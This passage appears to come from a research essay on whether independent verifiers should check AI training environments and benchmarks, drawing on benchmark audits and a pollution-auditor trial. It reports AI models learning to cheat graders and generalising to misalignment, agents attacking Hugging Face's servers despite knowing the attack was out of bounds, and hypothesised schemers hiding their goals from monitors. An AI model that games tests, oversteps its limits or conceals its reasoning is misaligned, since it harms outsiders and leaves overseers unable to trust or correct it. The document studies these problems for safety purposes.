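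Because the model received hints, the study doesn't show how often ordinary training would end this way. Anthropic's later experiment with 80 flawed environments supports the same conclusion, but Anthropic ran that one too. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, discusses the 2025 study alongside earlier work with similar results. In that earlier work, Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks that could be exploited in increasingly serious ways. Success at the milder forms of cheating made the later ones more likely, and in some cases the models tampered with their own rewards without being trained to.

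The closest independent replication is by Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*. They trained an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests and told it about the loopholes. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to. Training with the loopholes closed also kept misalignment lower, as did giving the model permission to cheat.

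Jose and Stastny then tried giving the permission in advance, by training the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented cheating as a way to help developers find weaknesses. Afterwards the model spoke well of cheating and defended that view when challenged. But once it had learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on their combined measure of misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents. Every run with the documents scored higher than every run without them. With four runs in one group and five in the other, that would happen by chance only once in 126 times. The model's stated beliefs before RL were therefore a poor guide to what RL would do to it, so a verifier who relies on interviewing the model could be misled.

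Other attempts with open models have produced weaker effects. In one, the models reliably learned to cheat but became misaligned only in some runs, and Jose and Stastny note that giving them permission to cheat had no measurable benefit. In another, two large models learned to cheat without any hints in a more varied set of coding environments. They also cheated on some unfamiliar tasks but showed almost no wider misalignment. The models, the hints or the variety of the environments could explain the difference, but nobody has yet separated their effects. A flawed grader therefore does not necessarily cause misalignment beyond cheating.

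Even a model without a corrupted character may hurt outsiders if the easiest way to get a high score is to attack someone else's computers. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, even though they had noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of bounds. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) suggest in *It's Just a Small Weapon* that training that rewards rule-breaking could be one factor behind such incidents, but their experiments did not test this hypothesis on the models involved.

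They did test whether teaching a model good rules first would protect it. They trained a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, to follow a written constitution that forbade gaming evaluations, and then trained it in coding environments that rewarded cheating. Without the constitution, such training raised the rate of cheating on one set of new tasks from 3% to 38%. The models with the constitution also learned to cheat, and automated monitors caught a smaller share of their cheating than of the cheating by models without it. In a second experiment, RL rewarded the models for answering harmful requests that were disguised in a particular way. The models with the constitution learned this more slowly, but by the end they answered about as often as the original model. In 92% of their harmful answers, they first reasoned that their rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the original model.

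A lab therefore can't count on good character training to make defective environments harmless. But none of these experiments compares an outside inspector with an inside one, and the patched environment in Jose and Stastny's experiment would have worked just as well no matter who patched it. Outside evaluators can also cause the harm they are meant to prevent. In a test by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), agents acted against real people and organisations, according to its *Incident Report*.

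### Claims that rest on secret data

If a lab announces that no grader saw its new model's private reasoning during training, readers can't tell whether the lab checked carefully or missed an error that exposed the reasoning, because it could make the claim in good faith either way. Verifying the claim requires the training data, which the lab can't publish without helping its competitors. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes that an independent party inspect the data and report only the conclusion.

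How much independent verification helps depends on how many false claims the verifier catches. If a reader thinks 80% of vendors' and labs' claims are true, a claim alone leaves the reader 80% confident in it. If a verifier passes every true claim and catches 60% of the false ones, a pass raises that confidence to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4), or 91%. If the verifier catches only 10% of the false ones, a pass raises it to just 82%. A reader who didn't know how weak the verification was might still be reassured, and Apollo Research warned in 2023 that companies could use audits to give this kind of false reassurance.

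This argument, unlike those from incentives and outside harm, holds even if the lab's work is flawless. For example, an outsider with access to OpenAI's training records could have judged the reasons that its staff could not share with Redwood Research. A careful lab has more to gain from independent verification than a careless one, because outsiders currently can't tell the two apart.

The argument for independent verifiers applies only when someone outside the lab relies on the claim. A lab that finds a broken training task and deletes it, for example, doesn't need to prove anything to outsiders. Most of a vendor's claims are also easier to check than a lab's, because the buyer can open the files and run the tests. The main exceptions are claims about who wrote a task and whether it is exclusive to the buyer.

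### What an outsider may notice

Competition and antitrust law make it hard for labs to share what they learn, so each lab's team learns mainly from its own mistakes. If each of five labs makes a certain rare error once every five years, a verifier working with all five sees it about once a year, and can check all of them for it after the first case. Apollo Research adds that the cost of building good tools is easier to justify when several labs will use them.

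This argument applies more to labs than to vendors, because a vendor with several customers already sees more than one lab's work. The verifier's advantage also depends on its contracts. If each lab forbids the verifier to reuse what it learns from their work together, it may do little better than five separate teams.

An outsider may also have different blind spots, as Jongwon Park replied to Meinke. To see when this matters, suppose that 10% of the defects in a lab's tasks depend on an assumption that everyone on the team shares, so no insider notices them, and that each insider independently misses 20% of the rest. An outsider who doesn't share the assumption, but knows the systems less well, misses half of all defects.

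| Reviewers | Share of defects that all of them miss |
|---|---|
| One insider | 28% |
| Two insiders | 13.6% |
| One insider and the outsider | 14% |
| Three insiders | 10.7% |
| Four insiders | 10.1% |
| Three insiders and the outsider | 5.4% |

A lab with one reviewer does slightly better by adding a second insider than by adding a less skilled outsider. But a lab with three reviewers gains almost nothing from a fourth insider, while the outsider halves the number of problems that get through review. If these assumptions are roughly right, the labs that already check most thoroughly have the most to gain from an outsider's different view. The benefit shrinks if the outsider once worked on the same team, or if both sides use the same language model to read rollouts.

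Vendors also miss flaws in their own tasks, but a lab that inspects the tasks it buys already provides a second check. The case for independent verifiers is strongest for tasks that a lab builds for itself, because they don't get that check.

### Meinke's case for examining training runs

Alex Meinke's proposal uses several of these arguments and adds a reason to examine a model's training as well as the finished model. He worries about a model with a stable hidden goal, ambitious enough that pursuing it could end with people losing control. Testers should be able to catch such a model by examining the finished version, unless it never misbehaves visibly while the lab has effective oversight and its reasoning is also so hard to read that nobody can predict what it would do in other circumstances.

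Meinke expects a model to be worse at both partway through training. He thinks scheming would most likely come from RL on long tasks, which teaches models to plan towards goals. On some tasks the model would lose reward by acting on its own goal, so it tries behaving as its trainers want, and training then reinforces the pretence. Pretending should be difficult at first, so the model will probably write down some of its reasoning. Meinke notes that models from OpenAI and Anthropic already write about how their environments will grade them, and seem to do so more as training goes on. Training might instead bring out a villainous character that the model absorbed from the text it was first trained on. That would need no written planning, but Meinke expects such a model to misbehave clumsily before it learns what the lab can detect.

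Further training may then remove the evidence. A lab penalises the misbehaviour it catches, which could leave a model that misbehaves only when it is confident it won't be caught. Penalties for long answers discourage the model from writing out a strategy it has practised many times. If staff see alarming reasoning and train the model on examples of nicer reasoning, the alarming words may disappear while the goal remains. Each such fix can be sensible, but enough of them in effect train the model to keep its reasoning looking harmless.

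Meinke's argument depends on scheming, if it arises, being detectable at some point in training and much harder to detect at the end. He puts the chance that both are true at somewhat over 50%. If the two were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of about 71%. He is less sure that the written evidence will fade than that the behaviour will. If scheming remains visible in the finished model, ordinary tests are enough, and if it is never visible, examining the training won't help either. He would want the assessments even if his scenario were only plausible, and he does not expect them to delay releases, since most of the work can run alongside training.

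Apollo Research divides the work into tests of checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), inspections of the training data, and reviews of what the lab noticed and changed along the way. The inspections would cover RL environments and rollouts. If a checkpoint schemes in a test, its rollouts can show whether training ever rewarded it for doing so. They may also show whether one broken dataset caused the behaviour or hundreds of environments each encouraged it slightly. A single dataset is much easier to fix, and Apollo Research worries that a lab's own team will feel pressure to conclude that the cause was that simple.

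The case for examining training does not by itself justify bringing in outsiders. Labs already examine parts of their own training runs, and their staff could see evidence that disappears by the end of training just as well as outsiders could. Meinke's reasons for using a third party are incentives, credibility and pooled expertise. A specialist can pool expertise only if several labs take part, so he wants the assessments to become normal practice.

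He also acknowledges a practical difficulty with his proposal. Nobody has yet seen a schemer arise in ordinary training, so nobody knows how to test for one properly, even with complete access. Outsiders can't develop a method without seeing real training runs, but labs have little reason to share their most valuable secrets with people who don't have a proven method. Apollo Research suggests starting with an old run, or with the data from between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently. If the lab had already worked out what caused the change, it could check whether the outsiders reached the same answer.

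## Whether outside checks find defects that the makers missed

Anyone can download a public benchmark, run its graders and publish the results, so public benchmarks provide a test of the arguments for and against outside checks. Several groups have audited them since 2024, and in a few cases the makers, a lab and an outsider all examined the same tasks. Most of these benchmarks concern programming, and their tasks resemble the rent example.

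### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, gives models bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects and grades their repairs with tests from the projects' own fixes. In 2024 OpenAI suspected that many of the tasks were unfair. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 of them. Three developers labelled each task separately, and OpenAI discarded it if any of them reported a serious fault, which removed 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI and the original makers released 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified. On the SWE-bench website, the makers say that human reviewers checked that the tests are correct and the tasks solvable.

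OpenAI had an interest in the result, since unfair tasks lower a lab's scores. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original set to 33.2% on the new one. But OpenAI also used the benchmark in its safety policy to judge how far its models could act on their own, and underestimating a model is dangerous there. Both motives gave OpenAI a reason to look for unfair failures, and it asked the developers mainly about those. The developers rated whether the description was too vague and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. They could report that a test was too easy to satisfy only in a box for other comments.

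Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported on 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found 59.4% of the tasks seriously flawed.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of one particular solution. One task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, just as the test in the rent example calls `is_leap`. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the description didn't specify. One such task came from a fix for three bugs, but its description covers only one.

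The 59% amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. OpenAI did not audit 362 of the tasks, so 16% is a minimum error rate for the whole benchmark. The unaudited tasks are unlikely to contain many false fails, because o3 solved them reliably, but they could contain any number of false passes. A task whose tests accepted almost anything would have looked easy and been left out of the audit.

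The 2024 screening had looked for these same faults. It removed about 1,160 tasks and let through at least 82 flawed ones, so even if every removed task was flawed, it missed at least 6.6% of the flawed tasks. The real share is probably higher, since OpenAI admits that its strict rule also discarded some good tasks. A 7% miss rate would be respectable for human reviewers, but so many of the original tasks were flawed that about one in six of those that passed was still bad.

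By February 2026 the best published score was 80.9%. If no model could solve the 82 flawed tasks legitimately, the highest legitimate score would have been 83.6%, only 2.7 points higher, which left little room to measure further progress. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, the model recalled the software's release notes, which describe an option that the hidden tests required.

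OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. All three could recite parts of some tasks or their solutions. An outsider can therefore sometimes detect leaked answers by questioning a model, without seeing its training data. However, a model that recites nothing may still have been trained on the answers.

The admission about GPT-5.2 did not help OpenAI, which is a reason to think it was honest. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark it had helped to make and asked other labs to do the same.

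### Wrong repairs that the tests accept

Meanwhile, outsiders were looking for false passes. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Yu and colleagues that found insufficient tests in 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) reports a much higher figure, obtained by trying to fool the tests.

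Rajan, who gives no affiliation, checked 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified by having Claude Sonnet 4 write fixes that were meant to be wrong but still pass the project's own tests. A task counted as exploitable if at least one of these fixes passed. Nine tasks were exploitable in the first round, and five more were after the model saw why its earlier attempts had failed, making 14 in all, or about 29%. The model fees came to about $6, so the makers could have afforded to run the same check.

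Even if the 49 tasks were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 42%. But they all come from two of the benchmark's 12 projects, and the other ten may have better or worse tests. Rajan's definition also relies on the model having followed its instructions, with no separate step to confirm that a repair is wrong.

Rajan repeated the exercise on 20 tasks from R2E-Gym, a public set of 4,578 coding tasks for training models. This test is more relevant here because people build benchmarks more carefully than training tasks, or at least have more reason to. Four of the 20 tasks produced no usable result. Four of the other 16 were exploitable (25%, with a plausible range of 10% to 50%). Rajan tried only one wrong repair on each task, so a more persistent attacker would probably have found more exploitable tasks.

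To see whether weak tests affect real scores, Rajan compared the results of 134 models and agents on the same 49 tasks. They solved the 14 exploitable tasks more often than the other 35. Among tasks that human developers had rated equally difficult, the difference was 14 percentage points. The difference went the same way for 123 of the 134.

Rajan's 95% confidence interval, from 11.8 to 16.5 points, is probably too narrow because it treats the 134 results as independent, although every submission attempted the same tasks. If the 14 exploitable tasks are easier for some reason that the difficulty ratings don't reflect, nearly every model will do better on them, and adding more models won't reveal the mistake. The comparison also uses only records of passes, so it can't show how many of the extra passes were wrong repairs. Even taken at face value, a 14-point gain on 29% of the tasks would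 add only about four points to the overall score.

Rajan tried to repair the weak tests automatically by having a model write extra tests for 11 faulty tasks. A model then judged whether the new tests would catch the wrong repairs, and it approved 10 of the 11 tasks as fixed. Rajan ran a sample of eight approved tests, and only one worked as intended. One could not run properly, and six failed the correct solution too. A test for the rent task would do the same if it expected 29 days in February 2100. The judge model assessed what each test would check if it ran, but did not detect that some tests didn't run or checked for the wrong thing.

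Rajan next ran every new test on the known correct solution before showing the test to the judge, and 65 of 105 failed. The makers of SWE-rebench apply the same quick check to every task. After Rajan discarded the failing tests and asked for replacements, nine of the 11 tasks counted as repaired, though a model still decided whether the new tests would catch the wrong repairs. A verifier who relies on a model's opinion without running the tests could make a task worse and certify it as fixed.

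METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compared the automated tests with the judgement of software maintainers, who decided whether they would accept models' repairs. The maintainers would have accepted only 68% of the original human repairs, so METR rescaled the scores to make the human repairs count as 100%. On that scale, the maintainers' acceptance rate for models' repairs was on average about 24 percentage points below the automated score. Maintainers may turn down a repair that works but is badly written, so not all of this gap consists of false passes. A lab that trains on such tests would still be rewarding code that maintainers do not want.

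### SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified on 23 February 2026, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark that the data vendor Scale AI had published five months earlier. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, describe its tasks as realistic, complex problems of the kind that businesses face. It has 1,865 tasks, 731 of them public. According to Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro Public*, human experts rewrote vague task descriptions to ensure that the tasks were solvable.

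The next day Jonathan Gabor, who had already audited another benchmark, published *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an audit of 100 randomly chosen SWE-Bench Pro tasks. He used Claude to read the tasks and tests. Many tests barely checked the feature the task asked for. One task description says that invited people should be able to register without an email address, but both tests supply one. In another task, Scale AI had copied the tests as they were before the developers corrected a mistake, so a correct solution fails. Gabor also found that the experts' additions often went far beyond what the tests checked.

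A commenter on his post reported auditing the whole set and judging 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. The commenter had told the makers but received no reply.

In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks after reading the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. OpenAI then ran two separate reviews of the flagged tasks. In the first, AI agents investigated each task several times and a researcher made the final decision, which left 200 tasks classed as broken (27.4% of the 731). In the second, five software engineers reviewed each task, and the total was 249 (34.1%). OpenAI's summary figure is about 30%.

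Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have checked these labels. OpenAI also didn't closely review the 445 tasks that its filter passed, so it can't say how many broken tasks the filter missed. Reviewing a random sample of 50 or 100 of them would have given an estimate with little extra work.

OpenAI did look for false passes this time. The engineers judged that the main fault was tests that check too little in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents did so in 4.1%. That leaves about 25% of tasks with some other main fault, usually one that would make correct work fail. If no model could pass those tasks, the best possible score would be about 75%, yet the best models had already reached 80.3%. So models were passing some of the tasks that the engineers called broken. The models may have guessed what the hidden tests wanted or remembered the original code, or the engineers may have been too strict.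 "Broken" in these audits can therefore mean anything from impossible to unfair.

Datacurve, which was launching a rival benchmark, reached a similar result with a different method, checking individual verdicts. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* reports that about a third of the verdicts Datacurve reviewed were wrong. Datacurve stood to gain from that finding, but the problem is hard to dismiss as a competitor's complaint because OpenAI roughly agreed, even though it had to retract its own advice.

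Outsiders find some defects just by using a benchmark. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, says in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it found faults in the software it used to run the tasks and contributed fixes.

Gabor's warning came nearly five months before OpenAI's retraction. He found the problem with no more access than OpenAI had and much less money, but he had no way to make anyone act on it.

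### Terminal-Bench

Gabor had earlier audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. *Terminal-Bench* (2026) calls the benchmark carefully curated, which seems fair, because each task received an average of three hours of human review and the makers also had an AI agent look for ways to cheat. Few vendors can check a task that thoroughly when it sells for $200.

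Gabor's *Every Benchmark is Broken* examined a benchmark whose makers had deliberately searched for tasks with inadequate tests. Gabor had Claude Opus 4.5 rate how well each task's tests covered the job, from 1 to 5. It gave 15 tasks (17%) a 3 or lower, and after reading through them, Gabor judged that tasks with such ratings had real problems.

The makers later found a different set of problems. In May, they announced version 2.1 on the Terminal-Bench (2026) website, with repairs to 28 of the 89 tasks. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists three kinds of fault: outside software that had changed since the makers built the tasks, time or memory limits that were too tight for valid solutions, and instructions that did not match the tests. Most of these faults make valid solutions fail. Since the repairs, at least one model has solved every task.

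Buchanan, Linderman and Re report in *Benchmarks as Software* that the repairs raised scores by up to 12 percentage points across 19 agents but hardly changed their order, with a correlation of 0.958 between the old and new rankings. The faulty version was therefore nearly good enough for a buyer who only wants to know which model is better, but a 12-point difference could change a regulator's conclusion about whether a model can do a dangerous task. A lab training on the old version would also have penalized correct work on the faulty tasks.

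Because software can change after release, a task that was sound when a verifier approved it can be broken six months later. A check at the time of sale can't catch this, so the makers test the tasks continuously, using automatic checks and a model as judge.

### One method for many benchmarks

Earlier audits each used their own method, so their defect rates are hard to compare. Zhu and colleagues proposed a common standard in 2025, the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. It covers whether the tasks are valid, whether the scores reflect what the model did, and whether the makers report the benchmark's limits. Wang and colleagues point out that human experts had to apply it by hand to a fixed set of benchmarks.

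Wang's team, from Duke, Stanford and the company Together AI, built a tool that automatically applies the same set of questions to every task. The tool gives Claude each task's instruction, environment and tests, and requires evidence of every fault. The team ran it on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and counted a fault as major if it made the task unsolvable.

The tool reported major faults in 25.7% of tasks. Mathematics (13.2%) and coding (14.1%) had the lowest rates. The rate was 38.4% for professional tasks, which are the closest to the office work that labs now train on, and 42.2% for safety tasks, many of which depend on another model to grade a complicated answer. If the same pattern holds in training, the shift from coding to office work will bring more defects.

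These figures include false alarms. When the team checked 56 major findings from 12 well-known benchmarks, 73% were fully correct and 91% were at least partly correct. If those proportions held everywhere, the rate would fall from 25.7% to between 19% and 23%. The tool also missed 18 of the 57 defects that other people had already listed in three benchmarks.

One of those three lists came from the makers of Terminal-Bench, who had drafted their repairs without seeing the tool's results, so the comparison directly tests whether an outside check finds what the makers missed. The tool found 14 of the 21 separate defects in their draft and missed the other seven. It also flagged 11 tasks that the makers had not proposed to fix. Wang and colleagues checked by hand the tool's 11 findings on seven of those tasks and confirmed eight, so the tool found at least eight defects that the makers had missed.

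The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many defects both the tool and the makers missed. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking some fish, releasing them and counting how many turn up in a second catch. The tool found two-thirds of the defects the makers found. If the two searches were independent, the tool should have found about two-thirds of all defects, so its 22 confirmed defects suggest a total of about 33. Together they found 29, so about four would remain. The number missed is probably higher, because some defects are harder to find than others, whoever is looking.

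On eight benchmarks, the team ran the tool with and without records of models attempting the tasks. With the records, it flagged major faults in a further 8.5% of tasks on average. However, leaked tests and ambiguous descriptions were easier to see from the files alone. An outsider with only the files can do useful work but will miss some faults that a lab could see.

### From public benchmarks to private training tasks

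None of these outsiders could have audited tasks that a vendor had sold to a single lab. Outsiders can only guess at the quality of private tasks from public ones, which are a better guide to one of the two kinds of error than to the other.

The share of impossible tasks is probably lower in private training sets than in public benchmarks. A lab drops training tasks that its model never passes, whereas a benchmark keeps its hardest tasks because they help distinguish between the best models. As benchmark scores rise, impossible tasks make up a growing share of the remaining failures. But a lab's filter removes only tasks that the model never passes. If a test accepts one correct method and rejects another, some attempts will pass and the task will stay in training.

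Because the same filter can favour false passes, public figures may understate how common they are in private tasks. R2E-Gym is the only training set audited, and a quarter of the few of its tasks that were tested accepted a wrong repair on a single try. But those tasks are free, and a lab that pays $2,000 for a task and reads the rollouts may do better.

Another reason for concern is that many private coding tasks are made from the same kind of material as SWE-bench, a software project's history and its original tests. Developers rejected two-thirds of the SWE-bench tasks they screened. They were too strict, but a vendor that runs only the automatic validity test will still let most of the same faults through. Terminal-Bench's makers also say that several labs and data vendors called its tasks some of the highest-quality environments they had seen. Those labs and vendors knew the private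 market, and nearly a third of the tasks they praised needed repair. The praise is reported by the makers, so it shouldn't carry too much weight.

However, bad training tasks waste a lab's own compute, which gives the lab a reason to fix them that the maker of a free benchmark lacks. Anthropic's figure of over 10% for its own environments is lower than most public rates, but it is a share of environments, not tasks, and an automated review was already in use.

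Private training tasks probably include fewer impossible tasks than public benchmarks do, and produce at least as many false passes, but this is a guess that audits of public benchmarks can't confirm or refute.

### Makers, labs and outsiders compared

Outsiders found defects that makers had missed, even in benchmarks made with great care. They needed only a public model and a few dollars or days. But the makers and labs also found many of the defects, and OpenAI's two audits used far more expert labour than the outsiders could afford.

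The groups tended to find different kinds of defects. OpenAI's 2024 screening and February 2026 audit both concentrated on tests that reject correct solutions, as did most of the repairs to Terminal-Bench. Rajan, METR and Gabor mainly reported tests that accept incorrect solutions. Rajan also cites a Berkeley group that found 45 working exploits across eight major benchmarks. This pattern roughly fits the argument from incentives.

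Makers may also overlook false passes for an innocent reason. People investigate failed attempts, but a pass gives them no reason to look. OpenAI did look for false passes when it audited SWE-Bench Pro, and it found many. The defects a check finds seem to depend at least as much on which errors the checkers look for as on who employs them. An outsider's advantage may simply be that the makers don't choose which errors to look for.

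OpenAI's position also changed between its two audits. It had helped make SWE-bench Verified, so it was checking its own work, and the faults remained for 18 months. With SWE-Bench Pro, it was a customer checking a vendor's product. That audit came ten months after the benchmark was published and less than five months after OpenAI endorsed it, and OpenAI had an outsider's warning for nearly all of that time.

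The outside audits are less independent of one another than they look, because Gabor, Rajan and Wang's team all used versions of Claude to find faults. If Claude tends to miss some kind of defect, all three will have missed it, and so may Anthropic if it uses Claude to review its own environments.

The table lists the audits' defect rates, which are not directly comparable because some audits count only tasks that reject good work, some count only tasks that accept bad work, and others count both.

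| Task set | Made or vouched for by | Defects found by, and their interest | Share defective | Age when found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Its makers | OpenAI, whose models take the test, working with the makers | 68.3% of 1,699 discarded, some of them sound | Under 2 years |
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI and the makers of SWE-bench | OpenAI, checking its own earlier work | 82 of 138 often-failed tasks; at least 16% of all 500 | 18 months |
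| SWE-bench Verified | As above | Rajan, no stated interest | 14 of 49 accepted a repair meant to be wrong | 14 months |
| R2E-Gym (training tasks) | Its makers | Rajan, no stated interest | 4 of 16 accepted a repair meant to be wrong | About 14 months |
| SWE-Bench Pro, public part | Scale AI, a vendor; endorsed by OpenAI | OpenAI, a user whose models take the test | 200 to 249 of 731 (27–34%) | 10 months |
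| SWE-Bench Pro | As above | Datacurve, launching a rival benchmark | About a third of the verdicts reviewed | Under a year |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Its makers | Gabor, no stated interest | 15 of 89 (17%) with weak tests | A few months |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Its makers | The makers themselves | 28 of 89 (31%) | A few months |
| 168 benchmarks | Various | Wang and colleagues, who offer a free auditing tool | 25.7%, or roughly 19–23% without false alarms | Varies |

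## Whether paying and choosing the verifier biases the result

Gabor and Rajan audited public benchmarks without needing permission, and no lab could have replaced them with a more lenient auditor. But a verifier can see private tasks only if the vendor or the lab agrees, and one of the two may also be paying for the verification. The best evidence on how this arrangement affects findings comes from a randomised trial of pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

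### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has required plants with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit. Ordinarily the plant picks and pays an audit firm, which measures emissions on three visits and reports to the state's pollution regulator. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off a firm for a false report, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running. But plants paid an average of only about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, according to Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. A proper audit would have cost around 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

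The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, and randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years. They randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

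Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particles in their boiler smoke, but the repeat readings put 59% over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, 56% of the repeat readings were within the limit, while the share the auditors reported was 29 percentage points higher. Under the new rules, this gap was 23 points smaller, a reduction of about 80%.

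Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants the researchers had assigned to it than at plants that had hired it. The improvement therefore can't have come only from attracting more honest firms. But some false reporting continued, since 39% of the auditors' particle readings under the new rules were just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

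The plants under the new rules also polluted less. Their average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than the other plants', mainly because their waste water was cleaner. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, which falls to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. Most of the clean-up happened at the worst polluters, which were the most likely to be penalized after an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

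The researchers introduced the new rules as a package, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise that change separately. They also warn that the effect might fade after two years, for instance if the people repeating the readings began to collude with the auditors.

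### What carries over to AI

The old rules in Gujarat already included licences, the threat of losing them and compulsory rotation, but these did not keep auditors honest while the plants chose and paid them. Picking firms of good character would not have been enough either, because the same firms behaved differently under different rules. I expect both lessons to apply to AI.

Duflo and colleagues also cite a study by Strobl and Xia, who compared credit ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the rated companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business to lose.

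The size of the effect in Gujarat is a poor guide to AI, though, because the audits there were nearly worthless to begin with. Pollution readings are also easier to repeat than judgements about a model. Two teams can sample the same chimney ten days apart and expect similar numbers, but they might reasonably disagree about whether a model's reasoning shows an intention to deceive. Checks on tasks are closer to pollution readings, because a second verifier can submit the every-fourth-year rule to the rent task's hidden tests and see whether it passes.

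Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, and they could replace one another because they all did much the same job. AI evaluators are harder to swap, since a specialist in biological weapons can't stand in for a specialist in scheming. Gujarat also had a regulator that punished the worst offenders. An accurate report on an AI lab may change much less if nobody is likely to act on it.

The direction of the bias depends on which result the payer wants. A vendor buying a certificate wants a pass, and so does a lab about to publish its model's score. But a lab that hires someone to inspect a task before buying it might even welcome a few doubtful faults, since it could use them to negotiate a discount. It is therefore much less of a problem for a lab to pay for checks on a vendor's products than for checks on its own claims.

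### FrontierMath

The best-known dispute over funding in AI evaluation concerns FrontierMath, a benchmark of original, very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, the institute whose newsletter carried Barber and Denain's study, released FrontierMath in November 2024. OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems and owned them, but Epoch did not mention this at the launch, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know. Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support in a new version of its paper on 20 December. The same day, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, compared with about 2% for the best earlier models.

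The funding attracted wide attention only in January 2025, after a complaint on the forum LessWrong. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director and later a founder of the vendor Mechanize, replied that Epoch had made a mistake. Its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the o3 announcement, and he thought Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. Epoch promised to tell future contributors more clearly who was paying and who would see the problems.

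OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, and that Epoch was keeping a held-out set to test models independently. The set contained about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI did not have.

A held-out set of that size can catch only fairly blatant cheating. Suppose a model scores about 25% overall on 250 problems whose solutions the lab has seen and 50 whose solutions it hasn't. Its scores on the two sets would have to differ by about 13 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Epoch probably couldn't have detected a five-point gain on the 250 problems from training on their solutions.

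Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025, but Epoch pointed out that OpenAI had tested on a different selection of problems and might have used more computing power or a better setup. The gap between the two scores therefore doesn't show that OpenAI's was dishonest, though it does explain why readers wanted a result from someone other than the benchmark's owner. Epoch was in an awkward position to provide one because OpenAI was its customer.

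In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The funding probably doesn't explain these errors. A wrong reference answer makes correct solutions fail, which lowers OpenAI's score, so OpenAI had a reason to report such errors, and it had most of the solutions it needed to find them. A more likely explanation is that the benchmark was private, so few people could check its answers, whereas thousands could inspect SWE-bench's tests.

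The hidden contract mainly damaged trust. A mathematician who objected to working for OpenAI had no chance to refuse, and readers of the December announcement could not take into account a relationship they didn't know about.

### LawAI's objection to hired certifiers

Several proposed laws would have governments license private organisations to certify labs. In most of them, the lab would choose and pay its certifier. AI Frontiers' essay *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* calls this a key design flaw, because certifiers that need the labs' business have a financial reason not to set high standards. The essay accepts that private bodies may understand the technology better than a government agency does, and that competition is supposed to keep their standards up to date. But if the labs are the customers, certifiers may compete to be easy to satisfy.

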